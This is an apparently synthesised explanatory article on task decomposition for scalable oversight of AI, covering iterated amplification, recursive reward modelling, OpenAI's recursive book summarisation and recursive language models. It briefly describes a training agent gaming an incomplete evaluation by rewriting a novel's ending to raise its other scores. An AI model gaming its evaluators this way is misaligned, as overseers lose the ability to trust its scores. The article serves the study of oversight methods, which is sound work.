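# What makes a good task decomposition for overseeing AI: recursive splitting, independent subtasks and combinable answers

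## Why tasks are split for oversight, and the three properties asked of a split

Task decomposition replaces a task with several simpler subtasks whose answers help someone solve the original task or judge a solution to it. AI safety researchers study it as a method of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI work that people could not evaluate unaided. Someone who cannot judge a long technical report may still be able to judge a paragraph that answers one narrow question from it. Decomposition is meant to combine many such judgments into a verdict on the whole report.

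The need to split tasks arises first in training, where a model learns from a signal of which outputs are better or worse. A computer can calculate this signal for a video game from the score, but for most useful work a person has to provide it by demonstrating the task or comparing two of the model's outputs. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) describes how this fails when judging takes too much time or requires knowledge the person lacks. Both problems arise in judging a summary of an entire scientific sub-field. Training the model on an easily measured substitute, such as how many words in the summary relate to the topic, improves its score on that measure but may make the summary worse. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes another difficult case, work such as economic policy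 that a person could judge only by waiting years for the results.

The term "scalable oversight" has two standard definitions, one concerned with a shortage of human time and the other with a shortage of human ability. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an objective that people can evaluate but lack the time to evaluate often. Its example is an office-cleaning robot that should throw away stray candy wrappers but put aside stray phones. The robot could settle each case by asking the staff whether they have lost anything, but it cannot ask about every object. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs, so the person lacks ability as well as time. Splitting a task helps more directly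 with ability, since a narrow question usually demands less expertise. It saves time only if the person can leave most of the pieces to someone or something else.

In 2026 the shortage of time is the more pressing of the two. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that the volume of output threatens to overwhelm human review long before the content becomes too hard for experts to understand. They also found no documented case of a frontier laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production, so the evidence on decomposition for oversight comes almost entirely from experiments.

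### How a split works

Wu and colleagues set two conditions on a split. Each subtask must be simpler than its parent, the task it came from, and having the answers to the subtasks must help a person give a training signal for the parent. In their example, the parent task is "Write a research report on climate change interventions", and one subtask is to list the most promising interventions. That is still a large task, so they split it again into questions such as how effective reducing food waste is, and how nations might coordinate when each would gain by leaving the effort to the others.

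The result is a tree with the report at the top. A leaf task is a subtask that somebody solves directly instead of splitting further, such as the food-waste question. A composition task is to produce a parent's answer from its children's answers, such as turning the findings on food waste and the rest into a ranked list. A task's depth is its distance from the top task, and its height is its longest distance down to a leaf. The report has depth 0 and height 2, the list has depth 1 and height 1, and the food-waste question has depth 2 and height 0. Tasks at the same depth can have different heights. If the report also needed a simple definition of "intervention", that leaf would be directly below the report, with depth 1 and height 0.

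A model that works in such a tree needs only two operations, which Wu and colleagues call Decompose and Respond. In Decompose, the model asks for answers to a set of simpler tasks. In Respond, it answers a task given the answers to any simpler ones. A person can supervise either operation at any point in the tree. To judge the list of interventions, the supervisor reads the answers below it and checks whether the list follows from them, rather than researching each intervention from scratch. If a claim in the list looks odd, the supervisor can trace it to the leaf that produced it.

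All of this depends on the pieces being easier to judge than the whole. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) note that most existing scalable oversight protocols split hard tasks in this way. They add that a split can be useful even when some pieces still require judgements on which experts disagree. They consider it an open question how often the pieces of alignment research are easier to judge than the research as a whole.

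### Three properties

Almost any task can be split in some way, but most ways of splitting it don't help a supervisor. The textbook chapter *Task Decomposition*, from CeSIA, the French centre for AI safety, lists three properties of a good split and illustrates each with the task of summarising a book.

Recursive decomposability means that subtasks can themselves be split until every leaf is easy enough to solve or judge. A book can be split into chapters, the chapters into pages and the pages into paragraphs. A decomposition lacks this property if even one branch doesn't end in something a person could answer or check in the time available. For example, part of assessing whether a new AI system is safe might be judging how much an experiment on a different model reveals about the new one. Bowkis and colleagues use a question of this sort to show how the original difficulty can reappear inside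 a subtask, where a misjudgement can invalidate the whole assessment. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a framework for handing work to AI agents, turns the property into a stopping rule. If a subtask's output is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the system should split the subtask again, though the rule cannot guarantee that a further useful split exists.

CeSIA's second property, independence or modularity, requires that workers (the people or models that solve the subtasks) can complete them in parallel, without relying on each other or on the overall task. In the textbook's example, someone can summarise a paragraph without understanding the whole book. Independence combines two requirements, and a split may meet one but not the other. A subtask should be self-contained, so that a worker can answer it well from its stated input alone, and it should not have to wait for another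 subtask's answer. The test for self-containment is to give the subtask to someone who has seen nothing else and compare the result with the work of someone who knows the whole task. The second requirement is met if all the workers could start at the same time.

Neither test shows whether errors are independent. Two copies of one model can work in separate sessions, each with everything it needs, and still make the same mistake because they had the same training.

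Composability means that correct partial answers can be reliably combined into a correct whole answer. It can be tested by giving the aggregator, the person or model that combines the answers, only correct partial answers and checking whether the whole comes out right. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) gives an example of failure in which an AI agent has to book a restaurant that suits everyone in a group. The agent has correct code for looking up preferences, finding where they overlap and booking a table. The group gets one table if the agent finds the overlap and then books, but several unwanted reservations if it books a table for each preference before looking for the overlap.

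### Where the idea entered alignment

Three proposals from 2018 brought decomposition into AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. They split different things.

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, was presenting its project by May of that year. Ought's *Factored Cognition* defines its title as breaking sophisticated learning and reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. Its thought experiment starts with a person who has fifteen minutes at a computer to answer a question. If that person could hand up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, each with fifteen minutes of its own but working so fast that the answers appear at once, they could clearly answer more questions. Giving each copy 100 assistants too would add another 10,000 workers, and the process could continue. Ought wanted to split thinking itself. People would answer the pieces at first,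 in short sessions with little context, while the system recorded each step they took. A model would then train on the records to imitate the steps, and could take over more and more of the tree of tasks. Ought chose such small steps because it knew of no other concrete way to turn deliberation into data that a model could learn from. A 2022 tutorial by Ought gives a further reason, that people can supervise the steps of the reasoning directly instead of only the final result. It was an open question for the project, and still is, whether hard thinking can be split up this way.

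Christiano and colleagues, then at OpenAI, published iterated amplification, a training method that splits questions, in October 2018. A human expert, H, faces a question too hard to answer alone and poses a subquestion to the current model, X. H reads the answer, poses another, and after a fixed number of rounds answers the original question. The paper calls this combined system Amplify^H(X). X then learns to predict the combined system's answer in a single step. At the start X answers at random, so H is in effect working alone and X learns to copy the simplest answers. H can then use those to answer slightly harder questions, X learns to answer those too, and the cycle repeats. A second model learns to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines answers, so that the human need not take part in every round.

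The experiments were modest. They covered five algorithmic puzzles, and a hand-written rule did the splitting in place of a human. One puzzle gives the model a fixed reshuffling σ of up to 64 items and asks where item x ends up after many repetitions. The rule halves the problem:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

You can find where 40 repetitions take an item by asking where 20 take it, then where 20 more take it from there. The method learned all five puzzles almost as fast as ordinary training on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting rule per puzzle, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of worked examples. These results support the claim that a model can learn a hard task from someone who knows only how to split it, but as Christiano and colleagues say, they are not evidence that people can split real tasks.

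A month later, DeepMind's *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modelling. In ordinary reward modelling, a model learns from a person's feedback to score outcomes as the person would, and an agent then trains to earn high scores. The recursive version splits the evaluation of the work rather than the work itself. Suppose the agent in training writes fantasy novels. The user cannot read every draft, so an earlier agent summarises the plot, checks the grammar, traces how the characters develop and assesses the flow of the prose. The user combines these reports into a judgement, which is used to train the scoring model, and the scoring model is used to train the novel-writing agent. The earlier agent learned its own simpler job in the same way. The paper explicitly assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is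 easier than producing it. It leaves open whether the earlier agent's mistakes lead to larger ones in its successor.

### Producing, training and checking

These proposals put decomposition to different uses, and a split that serves one of them may be useless for another.

When the aim is to produce an answer, workers solve the pieces, an aggregator combines them, and a user acts on the result. All of the cost and delay counts, so it is very important whether the pieces can run in parallel. Composability is also very important, because a mistake in the final combining step goes straight to the user.

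A much worse split can still provide a training signal. Christiano and colleagues require only that the answers to the subquestions help "at all". If ten copies of the model working together do 10% better than one copy alone, the single copy can learn from their answers. The subquestions also don't have to be answered in parallel. In the reshuffling puzzle, the second subquestion can't be written until the first has been answered, and training still worked. After training, the model answers in its own way, without the tree.

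But training requires a more complete split than production does. Leike and colleagues insist that the split of the evaluation be exhaustive. If none of the reports on the novel covers its ending, a novel written by a person would probably still end tolerably, but an agent in training can change the ending in any way that raises its scores on everything else. They suggest having one agent propose the split and another look for aspects it leaves out.

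Checking starts from a finished answer, so the pieces are steps in the argument for it and nobody has to find the answer again. *AGISF Week 4*, a summary of a 2023 course on AI safety held in Paris, considers this the most robust use of splitting: even if some tasks cannot be carried out in pieces, splitting would still help people verify what a system of roughly human ability produces. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) tested a version of this. One expert who had read a film review wrote a true or false claim about it and supported the claim with subclaims and quotations, while a second added quotations meant to rebut them. Each judge saw only one step of the argument, so every step had to be self-contained. Under the combining rule, the whole claim failed if the judges found even one step unlikely to hold.

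The judges did no better than chance when they had no argument to read. With the longer arguments, and with cut-offs chosen afterwards to suit the data, the method accepted 11 of 49 claims. Ten of those 11 were true, but the method also rejected 14 true claims. With other reasonable cut-offs, as few as 60% of the accepted claims were true. The judges disagreed too much about single steps for the method to be reliable.

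In a much larger experiment from October 2026, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items of the kind that safety work involves, such as agents' plans that might be unsafe and transcripts that might contain deception. In one condition, a model split each item into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident of and left the rest to the person. Three-person panels were 62.5% accurate without help and 64.5% accurate with the split. But on the items that the same model got wrong when it worked alone, where an overseer is most needed, the panels' accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. A likely reason is that people had little left to work out for themselves, since on the largest of the eight datasets the model had already filled in 96% of the subtasks. Shi and colleagues caution that they compared the conditions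 observationally, so the split may not account for all of the fall.

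## A full example: summarising a book from summaries of its parts

In 2021 Wu and colleagues at OpenAI tested decomposition on summarising whole novels. Judging these summaries is slow because people have to know the novel first, and the labellers paid to write and judge summaries took over 12 hours on average to read a book. The team chose fiction because they expected it to be the hardest kind of book to summarise. A sentence from a novel usually describes some small event, so picking out key sentences is not enough to summarise the book.

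Splitting the books was as necessary for the model as for the labellers. The team started from GPT-3, a language model that could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, and the books they trained it on averaged over 100,000 words.

### From 200 passages to one summary

A fixed rule does the splitting, so the model never has to learn the Decompose operation. If a text is short enough, the model summarises it directly. If not, a program cuts it into pieces of similar length, where possible at a chapter or paragraph break, and the model summarises each one. The program then joins these summaries end to end, and the model summarises the joined text. For a typical book the tree looks like this:

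| Height | What the model summarises | Tasks per book | Longest summary allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (leaf) | about 600 tokens of the book | about 200 | 128 tokens |
| 1 | 10 to 13 leaf summaries | about 20 | 192 tokens |
| 2 | up to 8 summaries from height 1 | about 3 | 384 tokens |
| 3 | the summaries from height 2 | 1 | 384 tokens |

Each step is meant to shorten the text by a factor of 5 to 10, although the last step usually has less text to shorten. Trees rarely reach a height of 4 or more.

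Every task in the tree is to summarise some text, so one model can do them all. The team first trained separate models for the leaves and for height 1, but found that a single model did better.

A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense to someone who has not read the beginning, so the team gave the model the summaries of the preceding pieces at the same depth, as many as would fit. When it summarises pages 5 and 6, for example, it also has the summaries of pages 1 to 4. The drawback is that the model has to work through the pieces in order. The team also tried passing on the original text of the earlier pages, but this worked less well because GPT-3 had too little room for it.

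### What the labellers judged

The team trained the model on one task at a time. They ran their best current model over a book to fill in the tree, then picked a task from it. In a demonstration, a labeller wrote the summary for that task and the model learned to imitate it. In a comparison, the model wrote two summaries and the labeller chose the better one. The team trained a reward model on these choices, then trained the summarising model to score highly on it, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

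The labellers judged each summary on coverage, accuracy and coherence. In the higher tasks, they also judged whether it described larger developments in the story instead of listing events. They took its length into account, so the model could not get a better rating simply by writing more.

The early rounds used only the leaves at the start of each book. Later rounds used the first subtree, which is the first task at height 1 and its 10 to 13 leaves, and then the whole tree. The team chose this order because the model itself writes the input to higher tasks, and at first its writing was too poor to be worth a person's time.

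A labeller judged every summary only against its direct input. For a task at height 1, this meant reading a dozen short summaries instead of the thousands of tokens of the novel behind them, which made judging quick. If a leaf summary contained a false statement and the summary above repeated it, the labeller had no reason to mark the second summary down. Reward also did not pass between tasks, so training never favoured a leaf summary for being useful to the summaries above it. Wu and colleagues would have preferred labellers to judge each summary against the part of the book it covered, using the lower summaries as an aid and checking the original when something seemed odd. They decided against this because GPT-3 could take only a small input and because it meant extra work for everyone involved.

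Collecting data on whole books would have taken over 50 times as long per item. A labeller took more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, compared with 10 to 15 minutes for a typical summary in the tree. In the time labellers spent on about 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons, they could have summarised at most 2,000 books.

But that saving is per item, and a tree contains more than 200 items. A person took about six and a half minutes to read a passage and write a leaf summary, so writing all 200 would take over 21 hours, longer than reading and summarising the whole book. The split saved time only because the model did most of the tasks in each tree and people worked on a sample.

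### How good the summaries were

The final test used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, a website for readers. GPT-3's training data predated all of them. Two labellers read each book and each wrote a summary, then rated the models' summaries and each other's on a scale from 1 to 7.

Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, as did some of the human summaries. On average, though, the model scored well below the human writers. Its whole-book summaries also scored lower than its work on any single kind of task in the tree, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors from every level ending up in the final text.

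A model trained only on first subtrees did about as well on whole books as a model trained on full trees, even though its training included no later chapters and no tasks above height 1. This suggests that people may not have to supervise every level of repeated splitting, at least when the task has the same form at each level.

When the team moved the boundaries between passages, the final summary changed a good deal, even though the model was set to always pick the most likely next word.

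Another test gives a rough idea of how much information is lost as summaries are combined. The team had a second model answer questions from NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and films, using only the summaries. It did better with the summaries one level below the top, joined together, than with the shorter final summary. In a small trial, the team also added the question to every task in the tree, asking for an answer or, if there wasn't one, a summary of anything relevant. The final text contained a correct answer to 29 of 100 questions, compared with 10 for ordinary final summaries. The ordinary summaries had left out answers that the model could find when given the question. The drawback of this method is that the model has to go through the whole book again for each question.

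### Where the summaries failed

The clearest example of a subtask that wasn't self-contained comes from *Pride and Prejudice*. In one passage, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Later tasks could not correct this, because only the leaf tasks include any of the original text.

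Passing earlier summaries forward helps with events that have already happened, if one of those summaries mentions them, but not with events that come later. In a mystery novel, a detail in the second chapter may matter only once the detective explains the crime, so a model summarising that chapter may leave it out. Flashbacks and stories told out of order also caused trouble. All six non-fiction books in the test were among the eleven whose model summaries were rated highest. This may be because their chapters depend less on one another, but six books are too few to be sure.

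The labellers' most common complaint was that the model mixed up the characters. In Yaa Gyasi's novel *Transcendent Kingdom*, Gifty's brother Nana dies of an overdose. In one of the model's summaries, a brother called Buzz dies of an overdose in the first paragraph and Nana dies of one in the second, apparently because different passages use different names for him. Each paragraph might accurately summarise its own passages. The mistake appears only when the two are combined, and by then the model has no text showing that Buzz and Nana are the same person.

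In that case the combined summary was false, but in others it was accurate and still missed the point. Wu and colleagues describe a love or a resentment that builds up through many small details, each too minor for a chapter summary to include. The book summary could then leave out a main theme even if every chapter summary was correct. They thought a model that learned how to split a book, instead of following a fixed rule, might avoid some of the other failures but perhaps not this one.

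Many of the final summaries also read more like a list of events than like something a person would write. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* left out that he became president. More training on the top task should have helped, but the last and longest round of full-tree training made the largest model worse, and the team could not find out why or rule out a bug. They noticed that labellers agreed with each other less when the input summaries were less coherent, so the human judgements that the model learned from were less reliable higher up the tree.

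A program can always cut a book into pieces that are short enough to summarise easily. The difficulty was that each piece left out information from the rest of the book, and the model could not recover all of it when it joined them.

### Merged summaries and whole-book summaries since then

Researchers now call this method hierarchical merging. *BooookScore*, a 2024 study by Chang and colleagues, instructed ready-made models to summarise and merge, without the special training. It also used incremental updating, in which the model revises one running summary as it works through the book. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) still uses both methods for books too long for the model. But some models can now take in a million tokens or more, enough for almost any novel, so summarising the whole text in one pass is an alternative to splitting it.

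The most careful comparison of merging with one-pass summarising is Ou and Lapata's *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025), which used Meta's Llama 3.1 models on 194 books published after 2022. One measure splits a summary into single facts and counts how many it shares with an expert's summary. The larger model scored 42.2 when it merged and 35.2 when it worked in one pass. The two methods were level on agreement with the book itself, at 57.8 and 57.9. Merging therefore captured more of what the expert thought important but was no more accurate. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the one-pass method, because Llama 3.1 can take in 128,000 tokens and the average book had 133,000, so the model did not see part of many books.

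Ou and Lapata also tried something close to the design that OpenAI's team wanted for its labellers. At each merging step, they gave the model key sentences from the book along with the summaries. This raised the score for shared facts from 42.2 to 45.6. When the sentences replaced the summaries, the score fell to 23.5, because the model filled its summary with casual dialogue and descriptions of scenes. They also checked the summaries of one book by hand, claim by claim. About 73% of the claims were correct when the model had both summaries and sentences, compared with about 60% for plain merging and for the one-pass method.

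The size of the pieces can matter a great deal. In *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 summarise book texts of 128,000 tokens and measured how many words and phrases each result shared with a reference summary. Llama scored 0.16 with pieces of 1,000 tokens, 0.28 with pieces of 8,000, 0.21 with pieces of 64,000, and 0.19 when it took the whole text at once. For GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, the best piece size gave only a slight advantage, 0.15 against 0.13. The best size for Llama was about 13 times the size of the leaves OpenAI had used in 2021.

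Splitting made the model less accurate on one task in the same experiments. The model had to name an unidentified speaker in a long script, using clues scattered through the conversations. Llama was right 18% of the time with the whole script and 4% with the smallest pieces. Clues scattered through a mystery novel pose the same difficulty.

Summaries made from pieces are still awkward to read. *NexusSum* (Kim and Kim, 2025) describes a system that summarises a story piece by piece, joins the results and compresses them in stages. Experts on Korean television drama rated its summaries of three series from 1 to 5. The summaries scored higher than one-pass summaries for including the key events (4.17 against 3.5) but lower for readability (2.17 against 4.17). They were also nearly three times as long, which could explain both differences. When a further step rewrote them at about the length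 of the one-pass summaries, the score for key events stayed at 4.17 and readability rose to 3.67, but factual accuracy fell from 4 to 3.67. With only three series this is weak evidence, but it suggests that much of the "list of events" problem is a matter of style that a final rewrite can improve.

All three of these comparisons used models from 2024. Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) studied newer ones in *Attention Flows*, comparing nine models' summaries of 150 novels with Wikipedia's plot summaries. They matched each sentence of a summary to the chapters it describes. Wikipedia's summaries skipped 22% of the chapters, and those by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro skipped 24%. Those by OpenAI's GPT 5.4 skipped 17%, even though the models' averages include trials in which they were given only the title and author. Most of the models gave more weight to the end of the book than Wikipedia's writers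 did, and this imbalance was worse when they had the full text. The labellers in 2021 had noticed the opposite fault in merged summaries, which dwelt too much on the early chapters.

Famous novels are a doubtful test, however, because a model may already know the plot. OpenAI's team saw signs of this in 2021, when their model's summary of a prequel to *The Hunger Games* mentioned characters who appear only in the original trilogy. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, measured the effect on 25 classics. They had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise each book once from the full text and once from memory, and then had the models judge which summary was more complete. For most books, the models chose the summary written from the full text. But they chose the one from memory in most of the trials with *Ulysses* and some of those with *The Count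 of Monte Cristo*, and Gemini also did better from memory on *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy*. A good summary of a classic is therefore poor evidence that a model used all the text it was given. Using recent books, as Ou and Lapata did, reduces this problem.

Neither Hicke and colleagues nor Fu and colleagues tried merging, so their work doesn't show whether a model like GPT 5.4 would still gain from it. The reason to split has changed, though. In 2021 the model could summarise a novel only by splitting it. Today's models can do it in one pass, and by one measure the best one-pass summaries cover a novel more fully than Wikipedia does. Merging is still used as a part of larger systems. *Mindscape-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation for Improved Long Context Understanding* (2025), for instance, describes a system for answering questions about long texts that summarises the pieces of a novel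 and merges those summaries in a single step.

The oversight problem remains even when a model can take in more text at once, because a person still needs 12 hours to read the book. Ou and Lapata checked only one book by hand for this reason. They cite an estimate that checking the claims about one book costs 200 to 250 dollars and takes ten hours, on top of the reading. Models can do some of the judging, and they can also work piece by piece. One method in *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (2025) has a model rate each chapter using a plot summary of the earlier ones, and then averages the ratings.

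Judging in pieces has the same weakness as summarising in pieces. *LongNovel* (2026) tests whether models can spot false statements in summaries of stories of up to 100,000 tokens. The task was hard for models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each summary covers a run of consecutive chapters, and finding the errors means comparing chapters that are far apart, so a judge who sees one passage at a time can miss them.

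## Splitting repeatedly until the pieces are easy

OpenAI's team could split novels with a fixed rule because length is easy to measure and every piece of a book is still a text to summarise. Most tasks have no such rule, so Wu and colleagues describe a general procedure in which a model or a person chooses between the Decompose and Respond operations at each step.

### One subtask at a time

The procedure starts with a task and an empty list of answered subtasks.

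1. Look at the task and the list, and decide whether they are enough to give an answer.
2. If they are not, write one subtask. Run the whole procedure on it, starting with a new empty list.
3. Add the subtask and its answer to the first list, and go back to step 1.
4. If they are enough, answer the task.

Step 2 makes the procedure recursive, since whoever works on the subtask can write further subtasks in turn.

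Writing one subtask at a time lets later subtasks use earlier answers. In the climate report, it makes sense to ask about food waste only once it has appeared on the list of promising interventions. A model that wrote every subtask at the start would have to guess what the list will contain. The disadvantage is that writing one subtask at a time is slower. If the list has ten interventions, ten workers could study them at once, but this procedure takes them one after another.

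Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Select-Then-Decompose*, used GPT-4o mini to compare writing one subtask at a time with planning all of them first. On short programming problems, the model got 89.9% right when it wrote one subtask at a time and 82.5% when it planned first. On competition mathematics, planning first did better, with 52.1% right compared with 44.7%. They attribute the difference to programming involving a lot of trial and revision, while a mathematical solution is more often a steady chain of steps.

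### What makes the splitting end

The procedure ends only if the tasks keep getting easier. One way to guarantee this is to find a whole-number measure of difficulty that is lower for every subtask than for its parent. A task of difficulty 20 can then have at most 20 levels of subtasks below it. Each task also needs a limit on its number of subtasks, or a model could keep writing them without ever answering.

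For the novels, text length was used to judge how difficult a piece was and when to stop splitting, but length is only a proxy for difficulty. The passage the model misread in *Pride and Prejudice* was short but not easy.

A split fails if even one subtask is as hard as the original task. Suppose a reviewer needs eight hours to check a program for security flaws. She splits the task into checking how the program handles passwords, which takes an hour, and checking for any other flaw. The second subtask still means reading the whole program, so it takes nearly eight hours. If she splits off nine more types of flaw in the same way, she has ten one-hour subtasks and one that still takes about eight hours. Splitting the program itself into parts would work better because every part is shorter, although she might miss a flaw that arises from how two parts interact.

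The composition task has to be easy too. In the book experiment, leaf summaries were limited in length, so even 13 of them came to at most 1,664 tokens, few enough for GPT-3 to process at once. Without the limit, the joined summaries could have been as long as the original passages, in which case splitting would not have helped.

In other tasks, nearly all of the difficulty is in combining the answers. To find out whether any two of 100 witness statements contradict each other, you could give each statement to a different worker. Each statement is easy to read, but somebody still has to compare the 4,950 pairs.

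### How many calls a tree takes

If every task above the leaves has b subtasks and all the leaves are at depth d, the tree has bᵈ leaves. The total number of tasks is

N = 1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ = (bᵈ⁺¹ − 1) / (b − 1)

Splitting each task into ten subtasks, to a depth of 3, produces 1,111 tasks. Of these, 1,000 are leaves, so most of the work is there, as it was with the novels.

The number of model calls depends on how the tasks are split. If a program writes the subtasks using a fixed rule, the model only answers, so a tree of N tasks takes N calls. If a model also writes the subtasks, one per call, that adds N − 1 calls, because every task except the top one is a subtask. The tree of 1,111 tasks then takes 2,221 calls.

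A larger branching factor makes the tree shallower. Splitting each task in two gives 1,024 leaves at a depth of 10, with 2,047 tasks in total. Splitting each task into 32 gives the same number of leaves at a depth of 2, with 1,057 tasks in total, but each composition task then has to combine 32 answers instead of two. If the subtasks can run in parallel, the shallower tree is also much faster because answers pass through fewer levels.

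If a measure of difficulty falls at every split, the splitting will eventually end, but it may produce too many pieces to solve. For example, a puzzle with 30 yes-or-no choices can be split by fixing the first choice as yes or as no, which gives two puzzles with 29 choices each. Fixing the next choice gives four with 28. Each puzzle is easier than its parent, but the full tree has more than a billion leaves.

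### Recursive language models

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system in which a model splits its own input by writing code. The system stores the user's prompt, which can be millions of tokens long, as a variable in a Python programming environment. At first the model is given only the prompt's length, its opening and a way to access parts of it, not the full text. The model then writes code, the environment runs it, and the model sees a shortened version of what it prints. This repeats until the model gives a final answer, which can be a variable that the code has built up.

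The code can cut the prompt into slices and call a language model on each one. Suppose the prompt contains 5,000 customer complaints and the user wants to know which product attracts the most complaints about safety. The model can write a loop that sends 50 complaints at a time to another model to identify those about safety, and stores the results by product. The second model can catch a complaint about a kettle that caught fire, which a search for the word "safety" would miss. Ordinary code then adds up the results, so the composition task is easy and exact.

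The loop makes a hundred calls but takes only a few lines to write. In most earlier systems of this kind, the model had to write out each subtask in full, so the length of its output limited how many it could delegate.

Zhang and colleagues set a maximum depth for the calls. At depth 0, the model can run code but can't call another model. At depth 1, it can call an ordinary model, which answers directly. At depths 2 and 3, the models it calls have their own programming environments and can split their slices again. A maximum depth is a crude stopping rule because it guarantees that the nesting ends but not that the pieces at the bottom are easy.

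### What deeper recursion adds

The first version of the paper went no deeper than one level of calls. A revision from around May 2026 compares depths 0 to 3, with GPT-5 at the top of the tree and the cheaper GPT-5 mini answering the calls:

| Test | Input length in tokens | GPT-5 alone | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOLONG-Pairs | 32,000 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
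| OOLONG | 131,000 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| CodeQA | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 6 to 11 million | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |

In OOLONG, the model gets a long list of questions, must classify each one by type, and then answers a question about the totals, such as which of two types is more common. OOLONG-Pairs requires it to consider nearly every pair of entries, so the work grows with the square of the list's length. CodeQA consists of multiple-choice questions about collections of program files. In BrowseComp-Plus, the model has to combine information from several of 1,000 documents to answer each question. GPT-5 alone scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because it can take in only 272,000 tokens.

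On OOLONG-Pairs, each extra level of recursion raised the score. But the largest gain, from 0.1 to 43.9, came at depth 0, when the model could handle the list with code but could not delegate. Calls to other models account for the further rise to 76.0. The test has only 20 questions, so the size of each gain is uncertain.

On OOLONG, the model did worse with code alone than when it read the list itself, because code can only sort questions by their keywords. One level of calls solved this problem. The next two levels together added two points, or one question out of 50. On CodeQA, the third level made results worse. Each CodeQA question depends on a fixed number of files, so there may be little left to split once the model has found them.

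Deeper recursion was not much more expensive on OOLONG-Pairs, where a question cost 33 cents on average at depth 1 and 39 cents at depth 3. Costs generally varied a lot between runs, though. The median run was cheaper than giving the whole prompt to GPT-5, but a few runs in which the model struggled to find an answer made the average run more expensive than that.

The results were worse with Qwen3-Coder, an open model from Alibaba. Its score on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 46.0 at depth 0 to 68.7 at depth 3, but its score on CodeQA fell with each added level, from 66.0 to 44.0. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to errors in the model's code, which often would not run, and more levels meant more places for these errors to occur.

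In March 2026, before the revision came out, *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) reported that a second level of splitting made two other open models perform worse. On OOLONG, DeepSeek v3.2 fell from 42.1 at depth 1 to 33.7 at depth 2, and Kimi K2 fell from 60 to 55. Kimi had scored 86.6 without splitting. DeepSeek scored zero without splitting, but only because it wrote long explanations instead of using the required format.

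Wang also used an easy test, in which the model has to find one item hidden in a long text. DeepSeek alone was right every time, in 3.6 seconds on average. It was right 85% of the time at depth 1 and 70% at depth 2, where it took 344.5 seconds. In one case DeepSeek was supposed to find invented "magic numbers" in the text but listed the real magic numbers of nuclear physics instead. In other cases it made repeated calls to check answers it already had. Wang blames the lack of a mechanism to make the model stop.

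Each of Wang's figures comes from a single run of 20 questions, so the drops on OOLONG amount to only one or two questions. The drop from 100% to 70% on the easy test amounts to six.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Neither found much benefit from a second level on OOLONG, where a slice of the list is already easy to sort. A second level clearly helped on OOLONG-Pairs, which Wang did not test and where a slice can still contain many pairs. Another level of splitting seems to help when the pieces are still hard and the model can write reliable code. If the pieces are already easy, it mainly adds chances for error.

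### Who decides on the split

A fixed rule takes almost no resources to run, and a supervisor knows in advance what each piece will cover. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Scaling of LLMs*, give the example of software development, where designers can prescribe the usual sequence of design, coding, review and testing. They point out that designers can also add steps to guard against a model's known weaknesses, such as having it recheck its answer. But a fixed rule can't adapt to cases its designers didn't expect.

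A person can adapt the split to each case, but in the tree of 1,111 tasks, somebody would have to write 1,110 subtasks. Iterated amplification avoids this work by having a model imitate the expert.

A model can easily write subtasks for any kind of task, but it may omit necessary ones or add irrelevant ones. Omissions are more serious for oversight, as in the example of the novel whose ending no report covers.

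Zhang and colleagues measured how much a person's advice can help, using LongCoT-Mini, a set of hard problems made of parts that depend on one another. GPT-5.2 alone solved 38.7% of them. It solved 50.6% when run as a recursive language model that chose its own splits, and 65.6% when the researchers also gave it hints on how to split the problems.

Results varied widely by subject. When the model chose its own splits, it improved from 36.6% to 93.0% on chess problems but fell from 26.0% to 5.6% on mathematics and from 40.4% to 11.0% on computer science. With the hints, it reached 32.0% on mathematics and 46.0% on computer science, slightly better than with no splitting. GPT-5.2 did not get the hints when it worked alone, so some of the improvement might come from the hints rather than the splitting. Still, a bad split was clearly worse than none in two of the five subjects, and people could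 correct this by describing the general form of the split, without writing every subtask.

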